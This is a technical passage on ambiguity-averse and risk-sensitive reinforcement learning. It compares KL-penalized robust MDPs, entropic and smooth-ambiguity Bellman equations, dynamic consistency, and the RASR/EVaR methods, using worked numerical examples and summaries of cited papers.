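A KL penalty bounds C. If the agent does not randomize, the adversary multiplies the probability of a run with total reward G by exp((V − G)/θ), where V is the policy's penalized value. Since V is at most H and G is at least 0, C is at most e^(H/θ). This bound is still very large when θ is much smaller than H.

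The bound for a KL ball replaces the exponential with a factor of 1/(ρ · p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, so rare outcomes can still make the bound large. He et al. need no such minimum for the penalty. In their tests on Frozen Lake, a small grid world where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, the robust policies beat the non-robust one in most altered environments.

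A table of states is impractical for large problems, so other work describes each state and action by d numerical features. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) derives a total shortfall of order H² d σ √K for the KL divergence in the linear case, where σ sets the degree of model uncertainty. This formula can apply only when σ is not too small, because it goes to zero with σ, while even an ordinary learner has to make mistakes.

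In *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) penalize the adversary by total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). They also penalize the agent for moving away from a reference policy, and they assume a "fail" state with no reward and no exit. Their average shortfall is of order d²H²/(α√K), where α measures how well every policy explores all the features. They summarize the rate as d²H²/√K, but α is at most about 1/d, so the bound is no better than d³H²/√K. In a small simulation, lower penalties produced more robust policies, and all of them held up better than non-robust methods when the transitions changed.

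### Caution without disagreement

The KL-penalized agent has one nominal model and no weights over alternative models. Its caution depends on how much the next state's value varies under that model, not on whether plausible models differ.

With equal weights on the possible compositions of Ellsberg's Urn I, the mean model is the same as Urn II. An agent that uses this mean as its nominal model, with θ = $20, values a $100 bet on red at about $13.73 from either urn. It is averse to both bets but, unlike most people, indifferent between them. The ring simulations are consistent with this, since the agent moved to the safest region as α, the known amount of noise in the nominal model, increased.

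An analyst could restore some information about ambiguity by choosing a separate θ for each state and action, with lower values where data are scarce. The Bellman equation still holds because the adversary already chooses separately for each state and action. But the analyst must then measure ambiguity separately, and common measures also include risk. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) connects soft robust MDPs to a popular family of methods that train several models on the same data and penalize actions whose predicted results vary. The variance of these predictions combines randomness within the models with disagreement between them. If two equally weighted models give probabilities of 1 and 0.8 for reaching a state worth 10 instead of one worth 0, the total variance is 9, of which 8 is risk and only 1 is disagreement. A single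 trusted model with a probability of 0.9 also has a variance of 9, all of it risk.

Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, start from several models, one estimated from each past episode. An adversary may shift the distribution over these models by a limited distance, and they prove that a policy's worst-case value is at least its average value over the models minus a penalty. The exact penalty depends on the policy and is hard to compute, so they suggest subtracting an upper bound on it. Because that bound is the same for every policy, subtracting it makes the value estimates more cautious without changing which policy looks best, so an agent that chooses its policy this way is ambiguity-neutral.

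## Penalizing changes to the beliefs over models

An adversary that changes the probabilities inside one model makes the agent cautious about known randomness. To make the agent cautious about ambiguity instead, an analyst can give it several weighted models and let the adversary change the weights, subject to a penalty set by θ-across. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) builds this adversary into the Bellman equation. Its agent applies the smooth rule with an exponential φ at every step.

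### A Bellman equation with tilted weights

For each state and action, the agent has weights b_i over models of where the action leads. If the next states have values v(s′), the expected return under model i is

R_i(s, a) = Σ P_i(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

As with multiplier preferences, the adversary tilts the weights towards models with low returns, so the action is worth the entropic value of these returns:

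Q(s, a) = −θ ln Σ b_i exp(−R_i(s, a)/θ)

Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with a known probability of 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. For a second action, the probability of reaching the better state is 1 under one model and 0.8 under another, and the two models have equal weight. If we ignore discounting and immediate rewards, an agent with θ-across = 2 values the first action at 9 and the second at 8.76, because the adversary raises the weight of the less favourable model from 0.5 to 0.73. An agent that uses the mean model with θ-within = 2 values both actions at 4.49.

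Grau-Moya and colleagues also penalize the agent for moving away from a default policy ρ, to represent limited capacity for deliberation. If κ is the price per unit of KL divergence from ρ, the value of a state is

v(s) = κ ln Σ ρ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/κ), summing over actions

The agent picks each action with probability proportional to ρ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/κ). If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0.5 and the default policy ρ is uniform, the agent picks the better action 82% of the time at κ = 1/3 and 99.6% of the time at κ = 1/11.

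The adversary can also become a helper that changes the weights in the agent's favour and pays the same penalty. This replaces θ with −θ in the formula for Q and makes the agent optimistic. Several familiar planners are limiting cases:

| Who changes the weights | θ | κ | Resulting planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Very large | Near zero | Bayesian: plans for the average of the models |
| Adversary | Near zero | Near zero | Robust: plans for the worst model |
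| Helper | Near zero | Near zero | Optimistic: plans for the best model |
| Either | Any | Very large | Follows the default policy |

If the agent is certain of the true transition probabilities and κ is near zero, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

The convergence proof first holds the policy and the changed weights fixed. This leaves an ordinary MDP with the penalties included in the reward, which has exactly one solution. The proof then shows that the value of the best policy against the best response is the only solution to the new Bellman equation. Finally, it shows that each pass shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, as in an ordinary MDP, whatever θ and κ are. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, 66 passes from a starting guess of zero bring the error below 0.01. Each pass can still take a lot of computation, because it averages over every plausible set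 of transition probabilities for every state and action.

### The model changes at every step

The recursion works because each step uses a newly drawn model, and the adversary can change the weights before each draw. The current state therefore contains everything relevant to the future. This is redrawn-model uncertainty, so the "Bayesian" planner in the table plans in the mean model and assigns no value to learning.

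Redrawing the model at every step can also make an agent much less cautious. Suppose a job lasts ten steps and pays 1.2 per step under one model and −0.8 under another, with equal weights, θ = 5 and no discounting. If the model is redrawn at every step, each step has an entropic value of about 0.10, so the whole job is worth about 1.0 and the agent accepts it. If one unknown model applies throughout, the job pays either 12 or −8 in total, which has an entropic value of about −4.6, so the agent refuses it. An entropic agent penalizes ambiguity very little when the stakes are small, but a fixed model combines the small stakes of each step into one large one.

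### The grid-world experiments

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the agent walks from a start tile to a goal. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into a hole, and either event returns the agent to the start. Each ordinary move has a reward of -0.01. Some "chance tiles" push the agent to a neighbouring tile at random, with unknown probabilities. The agent starts with a uniform belief over these probabilities.

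The first experiment compared four agents that did not learn. All had θ = 0.0025, which is so small compared with the rewards that the agents were close to pure pessimists or pure optimists.

| | Noisy choices (κ = 1/3) | Precise choices (κ = 1/11) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Broad lower corridor, relying on favourable chance tiles | Narrow lower corridor with two chance tiles |
| Pessimist | Broad upper corridor | Narrow upper corridor with no chance tiles |

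The noisy agents kept to broad corridors because a random misstep in a narrow one could land them in a hole. This confirms that the two parameters have different effects, but results at extreme temperatures tell us little about agents that fall between averaging over models and planning for the worst case.

In the second experiment, the agent updated its beliefs whenever it entered a chance tile, and replanned at every step. More optimistic agents entered chance tiles more often and so collected more data. Noisier agents also explored more, but the noise could permanently lower their rewards, whereas optimism stops affecting behaviour once enough data have removed the uncertainty. Early on, strong optimism could keep an agent committed to a bad policy.

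The learning agents were all optimists, with temperatures of 5, 0.2 and 0.05, so the experiment did not test whether a pessimist learns well. The scores are also hard to interpret because Grau-Moya and colleagues computed each average reward by simulating runs in the agent's current belief model, not in the true environment.

### An exponential utility over fixed models

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, keep the unknown model fixed. They argue that ambiguity matters more than risk in applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Their objective is the entropic value of the policy's expected return under each model, with the models weighted by the posterior. Their parameter β equals −1/θ for a cautious agent and is positive for one that seeks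 ambiguity.

They propose two algorithms. The first works backwards through the problem and keeps a separate value function for each model:

1. For every model, state and action, it computes the expected return Q_i(s, a), assuming that the agent follows the current policy afterwards.
2. In each state, it picks the action with the highest entropic value of these returns under the posterior weights.
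3. It updates each model's value function for the chosen action and repeats the process.

This is only an approximation. The algorithm evaluates each state as if the agent's problem began there, so it ignores what the agent might earn on paths that do not pass through that state. It also uses the same weights in every state, although reaching a state can be evidence about which model is true.

The second algorithm, a policy gradient method, samples models from the posterior, simulates the current policy in each, and averages the policy gradients with weights proportional to exp(−R_i/θ). These are the adversary's tilted weights again, so the policy improves most in the models where the agent does worst. The agent then uses the policy for one real episode, updates its posterior and plans again.

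Simulation noise can distort the weights. If a model produces returns of 10 and −10 with equal probability, its expected return is 0, so exp(−R/θ) should be 1. But at θ = 5, averaging the exponentials of single simulated returns gives 3.76. The algorithm therefore penalizes risk as well as ambiguity unless it simulates each model many times.

The experiments provide little evidence that caution helps. Over about 100 runs in a grid world, the cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically, apart from a small difference in how often they fell. The ambiguity-seeking agents explored too much and earned less. In an option-pricing problem, the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while those with β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary policy gradient agent. The theory predicts the opposite order, since β = −0.001 corresponds to θ = 1,000 and β = −0.1 to θ = 10. The difference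 is therefore probably due more to how training went than to the agents' attitudes to ambiguity.

### Why an agent may abandon its plan

With a fixed model, even an agent that solves its planning problem exactly may later refuse to carry out the plan. Suppose models A and B are equally likely and θ = 5. One of two signals arrives, with equal probability under both models, so the signal carries no information about which model is true. After signal 1, the agent can take a bet that pays 10 under A and −8 under B, or decline it and get 0. After signal 2, it has no choice and receives −10 under A and 10 under B.

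| | Expected return under A | Expected return under B | Entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal: plan to bet | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Before the signal: plan to decline | −5 | 5 | −2.17 |
| After signal 1: bet | 10 | −8 | −4.67 |
| After signal 1: decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the signal, the bet works as insurance. It pays under A, where signal 2 would bring a loss, so planning to bet makes the agent's expected return nearly the same under both models. After signal 1, the loss from signal 2 can no longer occur, so the agent sees the bet as a large ambiguous gamble and declines it.

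An ambiguity-neutral agent doesn't have this problem. The bet is worth 1 on average after signal 1 and adds 0.5 to the average return beforehand, so the agent takes it in both cases. For an entropic agent, let x and y be the payments after signals 1 and 2. Before the signal, the agent evaluates the average over models of

exp(−x/2θ) · exp(−y/2θ)

Both factors depend on which model is true, so the average of their product is not the product of their averages. The agent therefore cannot evaluate the two signals separately, which a Bellman equation would require.

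Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's first algorithm would decline the bet, because it evaluates the state after signal 1 on its own. In this example, it therefore chooses a plan worth −2.17 under its own objective when one worth 0.48 is available.

### The case against ambiguity aversion

Before the signal arrives, the agent would pay up to 2.64, the difference between the two plans, to choose without seeing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use this aversion to information as an argument against the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They also object that accepting those choices as rational leads to sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. They argue that most economists would consider such behaviour absurd or irrational.

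One of their examples uses an urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. The agent chooses between two bets: the first pays 10 if the ball is black or yellow, and the second pays 10 if it is red or yellow. A worst-case agent values the first bet at only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls, and the second at 6.67, because exactly 60 balls win. Now suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. If the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is at least one third, while the chance of red may be zero, so the agent switches to the first bet. It would therefore rather choose without the information. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2024) shows that an agent with the smooth rule φ(x) = ln(1 + x) makes the same switch. The paper's calculation leaves the weights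 on the models unchanged by the information, but the agent also switches if it updates them by Bayes' rule.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such an agent values commitment. If it could bind itself in advance to a plan for each signal, information would never hurt it. It avoids information only because it expects its later self to depart from the plan it prefers now. Siniscalchi agrees that ignoring this conflict would be irrational, since the agent could then end up with an option that is worse in every case. But an agent that predicts its later choices and plans around them avoids this, and Siniscalchi sees no general standard of rationality that it violates.

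According to Siniscalchi, an analyst has to give up at least part of one of three things:

- freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity
- dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plan it considered best at the start
- consequentialism, which means that choices depend only on what can still happen

An agent that predicts and accepts its own reversals gives up dynamic consistency. Under the other replies, the agent keeps dynamic consistency, at least for the best plan, but gives up something else.

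### Recursive smooth preferences

In *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009) build consistency into the definition of value. The agent first finds the value of its situation after each signal, then applies the smooth rule to those values one step earlier. These preferences allow dynamic programming and still keep the agent's beliefs separate from its attitude to ambiguity.

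In the example, the agent values its situation at 0 after signal 1, because it declines the bet, and at −6.62 after signal 2. The probabilities of the signals are known, so its value beforehand is the plain average, −3.31. Planning to bet would be worth −5.65, so the agent plans to decline and later does.

If this agent's state includes its current weights, it can update them by Bayes' rule and plan to learn, rather than treat the model as redrawn. In the ten-step job, the first payment reveals which model is true, so a recursive agent anticipates a total of 12 or −8 and refuses, which is the right choice when the model is fixed. Grau-Moya and colleagues' planner accepts the job because it leaves out this updating. But including the weights makes the planning problem much larger.

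The recursive agent sees no benefit in insurance across signals, such as a bet after signal 1 that offsets a loss after signal 2, even though the same unknown model determines both payments. It therefore generally ranks complete plans differently from the original smooth rule.

Strzalecki (2013) points out that recursive agents may also care about when they learn something, even if they can't use the information. Suppose a reward of 10 or −10 will arrive in two steps, depending on which of two equally likely models is true. At θ = 5 and γ = 0.9, the prospect is worth −5.10 if the agent learns the amount after one step and −5.37 if it learns it only when the reward arrives, so the agent would give up some reward to find out earlier. Discounting causes the difference because it shrinks the possible rewards before the agent applies the smooth rule in the first case but not in the second.

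### Rectangular beliefs

Another approach keeps the original smooth rule for complete plans and restricts the agent's beliefs so that reversals cannot occur. For the worst-case rule, the restriction is a form of rectangularity. Savochkin and colleagues look for a counterpart for the smooth rule with a strictly concave φ and two possible signals. Under some technical conditions, they prove that the agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism only in three cases:

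1. Every model gives signal 1 a probability of either zero or one, so each signal rules out part of the model set.
2. The models agree about everything that happens after each signal, so no ambiguity remains that could affect later choices.
3. φ is exponential, and the beliefs have a particular independent structure. Among models that give signal 1 the same probability, a model's predictions after signal 1 must carry no information about its predictions after signal 2. The ranking of options after a signal must also not depend on how likely the signal was.

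The exponential φ that most algorithms use is therefore almost the only choice that allows consistency when there is ambiguity both before and after the signal. The technical conditions exclude some unusual beliefs for which logarithms and powers would also work.

The example violates the third case because the same model applies after both signals. To satisfy this case, the agent would have to treat the model after signal 1 as independent of the model after signal 2, which gives four equally likely combinations. Planning to bet is then worth −3.47 and planning to decline −2.17, so the agent declines both before and after the signal, but it has given up the belief that one fixed model determines both payments.

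Independence does not guarantee consistency, because the temperature θ also has to change. Before the signal, each payment counts only half as much, which has the same effect as doubling θ. An agent that starts with θ = 5 must therefore use θ = 10 after the signal to be consistent. If the bet paid 10 or −4, an agent that still used θ = 5 after the signal would plan to take the bet and then decline it.

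### Commitment to the initial plan

A third approach lets the initial plan determine later choices. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an investor who does not know a stock's expected return and learns about it from prices. The paper shows that the ambiguity-averse problem has the same solution as an ordinary Bayesian problem with a distorted prior. The investor chooses the distortion once, at the start, then updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. This gives the investor no reason to abandon the plan, and any standard method for Bayesian problems can compute it.

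In the two-signal example, the distorted weights are 0.55 on A and 0.45 on B. Under these weights the bet has an expected return of 1.90 after signal 1, so the agent takes it and gets the full value of 0.48 that it expected at the start.

The agent gives up consequentialism, since its choice after signal 1 depends on what it would have been paid after signal 2. If those payments were zero, planning to bet would be worth −1.30, and the agent would decline the same bet. It must also keep using the distorted weights, because if it replans after signal 1 from its actual beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5, it declines the bet as before. Regular replanning, which Grau-Moya and colleagues and Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use for learning, would therefore break the commitment.

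Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff found a way for an agent to keep using the smooth rule after the signal without a separate commitment. The agent changes its weights so that the plan it originally ranked best stays best, although its ranking of other options may reverse. As Savochkin and colleagues note, the new weights depend on the chosen plan and on the agent's aversion to ambiguity, so they are not purely beliefs. In the example, this update raises the weight of model A from 0.5 to 0.98 after signal 1, although the signal carries no information about which model is true.

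## When caution about models reduces to ordinary risk aversion

Ambiguity-averse agents may abandon their plans because they treat uncertainty about models differently from randomness within a model. An agent that treats the two alike can plan much more easily, but its caution may then be ordinary risk aversion, unrelated to ambiguity.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if a coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. One coin is fair. The other is a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. In the mean model, each coin lands heads with probability one half. The table shows what the bet is worth to three agents.

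| Agent | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to ambiguity, neutral to risk (θ-across = 1) | 0 | −0.43 |
| Averse to risk, fully trusts its model weights (θ-within = 1) | −0.43 | 0 |
| θ-within = θ-across = 1 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

A bet on tails has the same values. The agent that is averse only to ambiguity therefore prefers the fair coin whichever side it bets on, just as most people prefer Ellsberg's urn with known contents. The agent with equal temperatures has no such preference. It would refuse to bet on either coin for the same reason, so its refusal to bet on the trick coin isn't evidence of ambiguity aversion.

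### Equal temperatures

Let P_i(x) be the probability of return x under model i, and define

L_i = Σ P_i(x) exp(−x/θ-within), summing over returns x

Under model i, the agent values the option at −θ-within · ln L_i. Applying the entropic formula again, this time across models, gives

V = −θ-across · ln Σ b_i L_i^r, where r = θ-within/θ-across

If both temperatures equal θ, then r = 1 and the sum is Σ P̄(x) exp(−x/θ), where P̄ is the mean model. The agent therefore uses the entropic value of the return in the mean model, and nothing else about the model set matters. If θ-across is lower than θ-within, r is above 1, which gives more influence to models under which the option does badly. An option whose L_i differs between models is then worth less than one with known odds and the same mean model, but it is worth more if θ-across is higher than θ-within.

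The chain rule for KL divergence, which Hansen and Miao use to separate changes to the weights from changes within each model, explains the same result from the adversary's side. With equal temperatures, the penalties for the two kinds of change add up to θ times a single divergence, which measures how far the adversary moves the joint distribution of model and return. The rule also splits this divergence into one part for the distribution of returns and another for the probability of each model given the return. The agent's payoff depends only on the return, so the adversary gains nothing by changing that probability, and its whole penalty comes from moving the returns away from their distribution in the mean model. With either coin, it raises the chance of losing from 0.5 to 0.88.

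Hansen and Sargent introduced the two temperatures in 2007 and noted that the two adjustments merge into one if the temperatures are equal. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves the converse: if the agent gives weight to more than one model, the combined penalty is a multiple of a single KL divergence only when the temperatures match. Hashidate also proves that, for a given θ-within, the exponential φ is the only continuous, increasing φ that always merges the two adjustments.

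There is no general reason for the temperatures to match. In one of Hashidate's examples, an investor has her own forecast and an adviser's. She may fear that each forecast is wrong, which is a doubt about the market, or that she relies too much on one of them, which is a doubt about her own judgment.

### Variance within and between models

When the stakes are small compared with the temperatures, Hashidate's approximation shows how the agent prices each kind of uncertainty:

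V ≈ average return − W/(2 · θ-within) − B/(2 · θ-across)

W is the average variance of the return within the models, and B is the variance of the expected return across them. Their sum is the variance of the return in the mean model. For the fair coin, W = 1 and B = 0, while for the trick coin, W = 0 and B = 1.

The earlier example has two actions that may lead to a state worth 10. The action with a known probability of 0.9 has W = 9 and B = 0, and the action with a probability of either 1 or 0.8 has W = 8 and B = 1. An agent with θ-within = 50 and θ-across = 10 values the known action at about 8.91 and the ambiguous one at about 8.86. If both temperatures are 10, it values both actions at 8.41.

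An observer who assumes that the agent has one temperature, θ′, will find that

1/θ′ ≈ (1 − R)/θ-within + R/θ-across, where R = B/(W + B)

Hashidate calls R the option's exposure to disagreement. The apparent temperature varies between options because R does. For example, suppose two forecasts both give a 30% chance of a normal year, but one gives a 50% chance of a boom and the other gives 20%. If the forecasts have equal weights, θ-within = 1 and θ-across = 3, then the implied temperature is 1 for a claim that pays 1 in a normal year and 1.06 for a claim that pays 1 in a boom. No single temperature fits both claims, so an analyst who fits one anyway will estimate a blend of the agent's attitudes to risk and ambiguity.

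The blend can be impossible to detect from small bets on one action. If the prior over the action's transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution as informative as n observations, every bet on the action's outcome has an exposure of 1/(n + 1). With n = 9 and θ-across = 10, an agent averse only to ambiguity treats small bets as a risk-averse agent with a temperature of 100 would in the mean model. The analyst could tell the two apart by comparing bets on an action the agent knows well with bets on one it has rarely tried, because their exposures differ.

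### Cautious but ambiguity-neutral

*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) defines ambiguity neutrality as evaluating options in the mean model, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. By this definition, an agent with equal temperatures is ambiguity-neutral. The definition is broader than plain averaging over models because it allows the agent to be risk-averse.

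They also propose testing for ambiguity aversion by checking how an agent responds when its beliefs about the models become more spread out around the same mean. Suppose the chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, instead of 0 or 1 as with the trick coin. A risk-neutral agent with θ-across = 1 values this bet at −0.02 and the trick-coin bet at −0.43. An agent with both temperatures at 1 values both bets at −0.43.

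Risk aversion within each model can even make an agent favour ambiguity. Van Oosten and Wang show that this happens when an agent calculates the CVaR of the outcomes under each model and then averages the results. If CVaR is taken over the worst half of outcomes, the fair coin is worth −1. The trick coin is worth 1 under one model and −1 under the other, which averages to 0, so the agent prefers the trick coin.

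The equal-temperature agent is indifferent between the coins only because there is one toss. Suppose the agent bets on heads twice with the same coin and both temperatures are 1. Two bets on the fair coin are together worth −0.87. With the trick coin, the agent wins both bets or loses both, so they are worth −1.33. The agent now prefers the fair coin, but only because its total winnings vary more with the trick coin. A risk-averse Bayesian with an exponential utility function would make the same choice. If someone instead picks a new trick coin at random before each toss, the two bets are worth −0.87 again. The agent can therefore plan with the mean transition probabilities if the model is redrawn at every step, but not in general if one unknown model applies throughout.

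### The RASR framework

In *RASR* (from "risk-averse" and "soft-robust"), Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) turned the equal-temperature rule into a planning method. The agent takes the entropic value of its discounted return within each model, then again across models with the same θ. They assume redrawn-model uncertainty and prove that the result equals the entropic value in the mean model. The planner therefore needs only the average transition probabilities from the posterior, as in Derman and colleagues' method, but unlike that method it is risk-averse.

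Hau and colleagues argue that it can be a modelling mistake to be averse to uncertainty about the model but neutral to randomness within it. A bad outcome is just as bad for a patient whether or not the doctor knew the odds. They also point out that treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently can make planning harder.

The method works because an agent can calculate an entropic value in stages. It first finds the entropic value of what follows each possible next state, then applies the entropic formula to those values. The exponential in the second calculation cancels the logarithm from the first, so the result is the same as applying the formula once to the whole return. This is called the tower property, which ordinary averages also have but CVaR does not.

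Discounting requires one more step. For any uncertain amount X,

−θ ln E[exp(−γX/θ)] = γ · ( −(θ/γ) ln E[exp(−X/(θ/γ))] )

where E is the expected value. Shrinking an amount by γ therefore has the same effect as raising the temperature to θ/γ and multiplying the result by γ. Repeating this at every step gives the Bellman equation

v_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (θ/γ^t) ln Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) exp(−γ^(t+1) v_(t+1)(s′)/θ) ]

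At step t the agent uses a temperature of θ/γ^t. Hau and colleagues measure its caution by a risk level that starts at 1/θ and shrinks by a factor of γ at each step. The best policy needs neither randomization nor a record of past states, but it may depend on the step number.

### A falling risk level and smaller stakes

The agent's attitude to the total discounted return stays the same as its risk level falls. The level falls because later rewards make up less of that total. At γ = 0.9 and θ = 5, an agent at the start would give up 6.6 to avoid an immediate bet that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. If the bet comes at step 10, it changes the total by only about 3.5, and the agent would give up 1.1 at the start to avoid it. This equals 3.2 in rewards at step 10, which is what an agent with a temperature of θ/0.9^10 ≈ 14.3 would give up to avoid the same bet if it were immediate.

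The agent must track the step number. If it replanned at step 10 as though it were at the start, it would go back to θ = 5 and might abandon its plan. Mortensen and Talebi warn about this inconsistency.

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, confirm that discounting causes the best entropic policy to change over time. They study undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually reaches a final state. If the optimal value is finite, the best entropic policy in these problems always takes the same action in a given state. They credit Chung and Sobel (1987) with earlier results on the discounted entropic problem.

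A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance that the task ends after each step if the agent is risk-neutral, but not if it is risk-averse. A reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 10, with no risk. If random endings replace the discount, the total still averages 10 but is uncertain, and its entropic value at θ = 5 is only 5.8. Su and colleagues therefore advise against using a discount factor to represent random endings when the agent is risk-averse.

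When there is no last step, the computer needs somewhere to start working backwards. Hau and colleagues use the Bellman equation for the first T steps and the risk-neutral policy for the mean model after that. Because discounting makes the agent nearly neutral about distant rewards, the loss is at most

Δr² γ^(2T) / (8θ(1 − γ)²)

where Δr is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With Δr = 1, θ = 1 and γ = 0.9, 34 steps keep the loss below 0.01.

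### Reward scale and entropic value at risk

The entropic value depends on the scale of the rewards. At θ = 1, a bet on the fair coin is worth −0.005 if the stake is 0.1, −0.43 if it is 1 and −9.3 if it is 10. The agent would therefore pay up to 5% of the stake to avoid the smallest bet and up to 93% to avoid the largest.

To remove this dependence, Hau and colleagues use the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which has a confidence level c instead of a fixed temperature:

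EVaR = max over θ > 0 of [ V_θ − θ ln(1/(1 − c)) ]

where V_θ is the entropic value at temperature θ. This is the formula for the worst expected value over a KL ball, with a radius of ln(1/(1 − c)). At c = 0.99, the adversary may choose any distribution of returns whose divergence from the mean model's is at most 4.6. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the EVaR by ten and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. At c = 0.2, for example, a bet on the fair coin is worth −0.64 for a stake of 1 and −6.4 for a stake of 10. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same confidence level, so it gives a cautious estimate of the tail average.

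EVaR lacks the tower property, but the policy with the highest EVaR is also the best entropic policy at some temperature. The algorithm solves the entropic problem for a grid of temperatures and keeps the policy with the highest score. A local search over temperatures could miss the best one, because the score may have several peaks. With c = 0.99, Δr = 1 and γ = 0.9, a grid of 76 temperatures guarantees an EVaR within 0.1 of the best. EVaR also depends only on the mean model here, so switching to it does not make the policy respond to ambiguity.

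Insensitivity to scale also may not match human behaviour. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) cites experiments in which people's ambiguity aversion varied with the stakes and fell as they became better off. The entropic value and EVaR cannot reproduce that fall, because adding the same amount to every return never changes the agent's choices under either.

### The RASR experiments

Hau and colleagues tested the EVaR version on three simulated problems. Uncertainty about the model is small in river-swim but can greatly affect the return, while in the population problem it is large but has little effect on the return. The inventory problem combines features of both. The table shows the EVaR at c = 0.99 for RASR and five of the seven methods they compared it with, and higher numbers are better.

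| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Same risk level at every step | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (averse only to ambiguity) | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| Derman and colleagues (neutral to both) | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |
| Lobo and colleagues (averse only to ambiguity) | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| Chow and coauthors (CVaR in the mean model) | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |

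RASR was also fast. On the population problem it took 24 seconds, while Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's method took about 31 hours.

RASR leads in the table partly because it is designed to maximize EVaR, which Hau and colleagues used as the score. They also measured CVaR at the same level, and RASR was best or tied for best on all three problems. But on the population problem, RASR's 1st-percentile return was −4,059, worse than the −3,976 for Derman and colleagues' method.

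The experiments provide little evidence about ambiguity because Hau and colleagues redrew the model at every step, so uncertainty about it acted as ordinary risk. Lobo and colleagues designed their objective for a fixed model, which puts it at a disadvantage here. RASR's aversion to risk most likely explains the rise from 7 to 50 on river-swim. Ambiguity aversion does not explain it, since RASR and Derman and colleagues' method both plan in the mean model.

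Using the same risk level at every step amounts to applying Zhang and colleagues' Bellman equation to the mean model, with a slightly different temperature. This method matched RASR on river-swim but was much too cautious on the population problem, where it gave distant risks as much weight as immediate ones.

### The price of a Bellman equation

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) show that it is mostly impossible to keep the convenience of RASR while making the agent averse only to ambiguity. They consider objectives that take the expected return under each model and then apply a risk measure across models. The measure must depend only on the probability distribution of those expected returns, and it must never fall when they rise. If such an objective satisfies a Bellman equation in general, it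 must be the average, the worst case or the best case.

Between these extremes, the agent's effective temperature depends on how likely it is to reach a decision, which is the same problem as in the two-signal example. Suppose a risk-neutral agent with θ-across = 5 has a known probability of 0.1 of reaching a bet that pays 10 under one model and −4 under another, with the models weighted equally. The bet is worth 0.25 to the agent at the start, so it plans to accept. When the agent reaches the bet, it values the bet at −0.83 and declines.

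Discounting also changes the temperature, but by the same amount in every state at a given step, so the agent only needs to know the step number. The probability of reaching a state differs between states and depends on the agent's policy. A Bellman equation includes only what can happen from the current state onwards, so it leaves this probability out. With both temperatures at 5, the agent has no such problem. It values the bet at −0.09 from the start and −0.83 on reaching it, so it declines both times.

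To make the agent respond to disagreement, an analyst can apply the ambiguity-averse rule separately at each step, as Grau-Moya and colleagues do. This restores a Bellman equation, but the agent's value then depends on when uncertainty resolves as well as on the total return. Su and colleagues object that such step-by-step measures are hard to interpret because they depend in complicated ways on the order of the rewards. Benyamine and colleagues instead suggest adding information to the state or improving the policy directly by gradient steps.

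How much an agent loses by ignoring disagreement between models depends partly on how it builds its single model. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a simulated driving task with a short route across three hazardous cells and a longer, safe detour. The short route is better on average but leads to a crash in about 27% of drives. A risk-averse agent that relied on observed crash frequencies was unsafe when it had few observations of the hazards. An agent that applied the same risk measure to a set of plausible models stayed safe throughout.

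The failure comes from using observed frequencies instead of the mean model. A 27% chance over three cells is about 10% per cell. From frequencies alone, an agent that has seen five safe crossings of a cell estimates its danger at zero. With a uniform prior, the estimate in the mean model is one in seven, so a risk-averse agent that plans in the mean model could also avoid the short route. But it would treat a cell with five safe crossings exactly like one with a long record of crashes in one crossing out of seven.

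## What agents trained to be ambiguity-averse do

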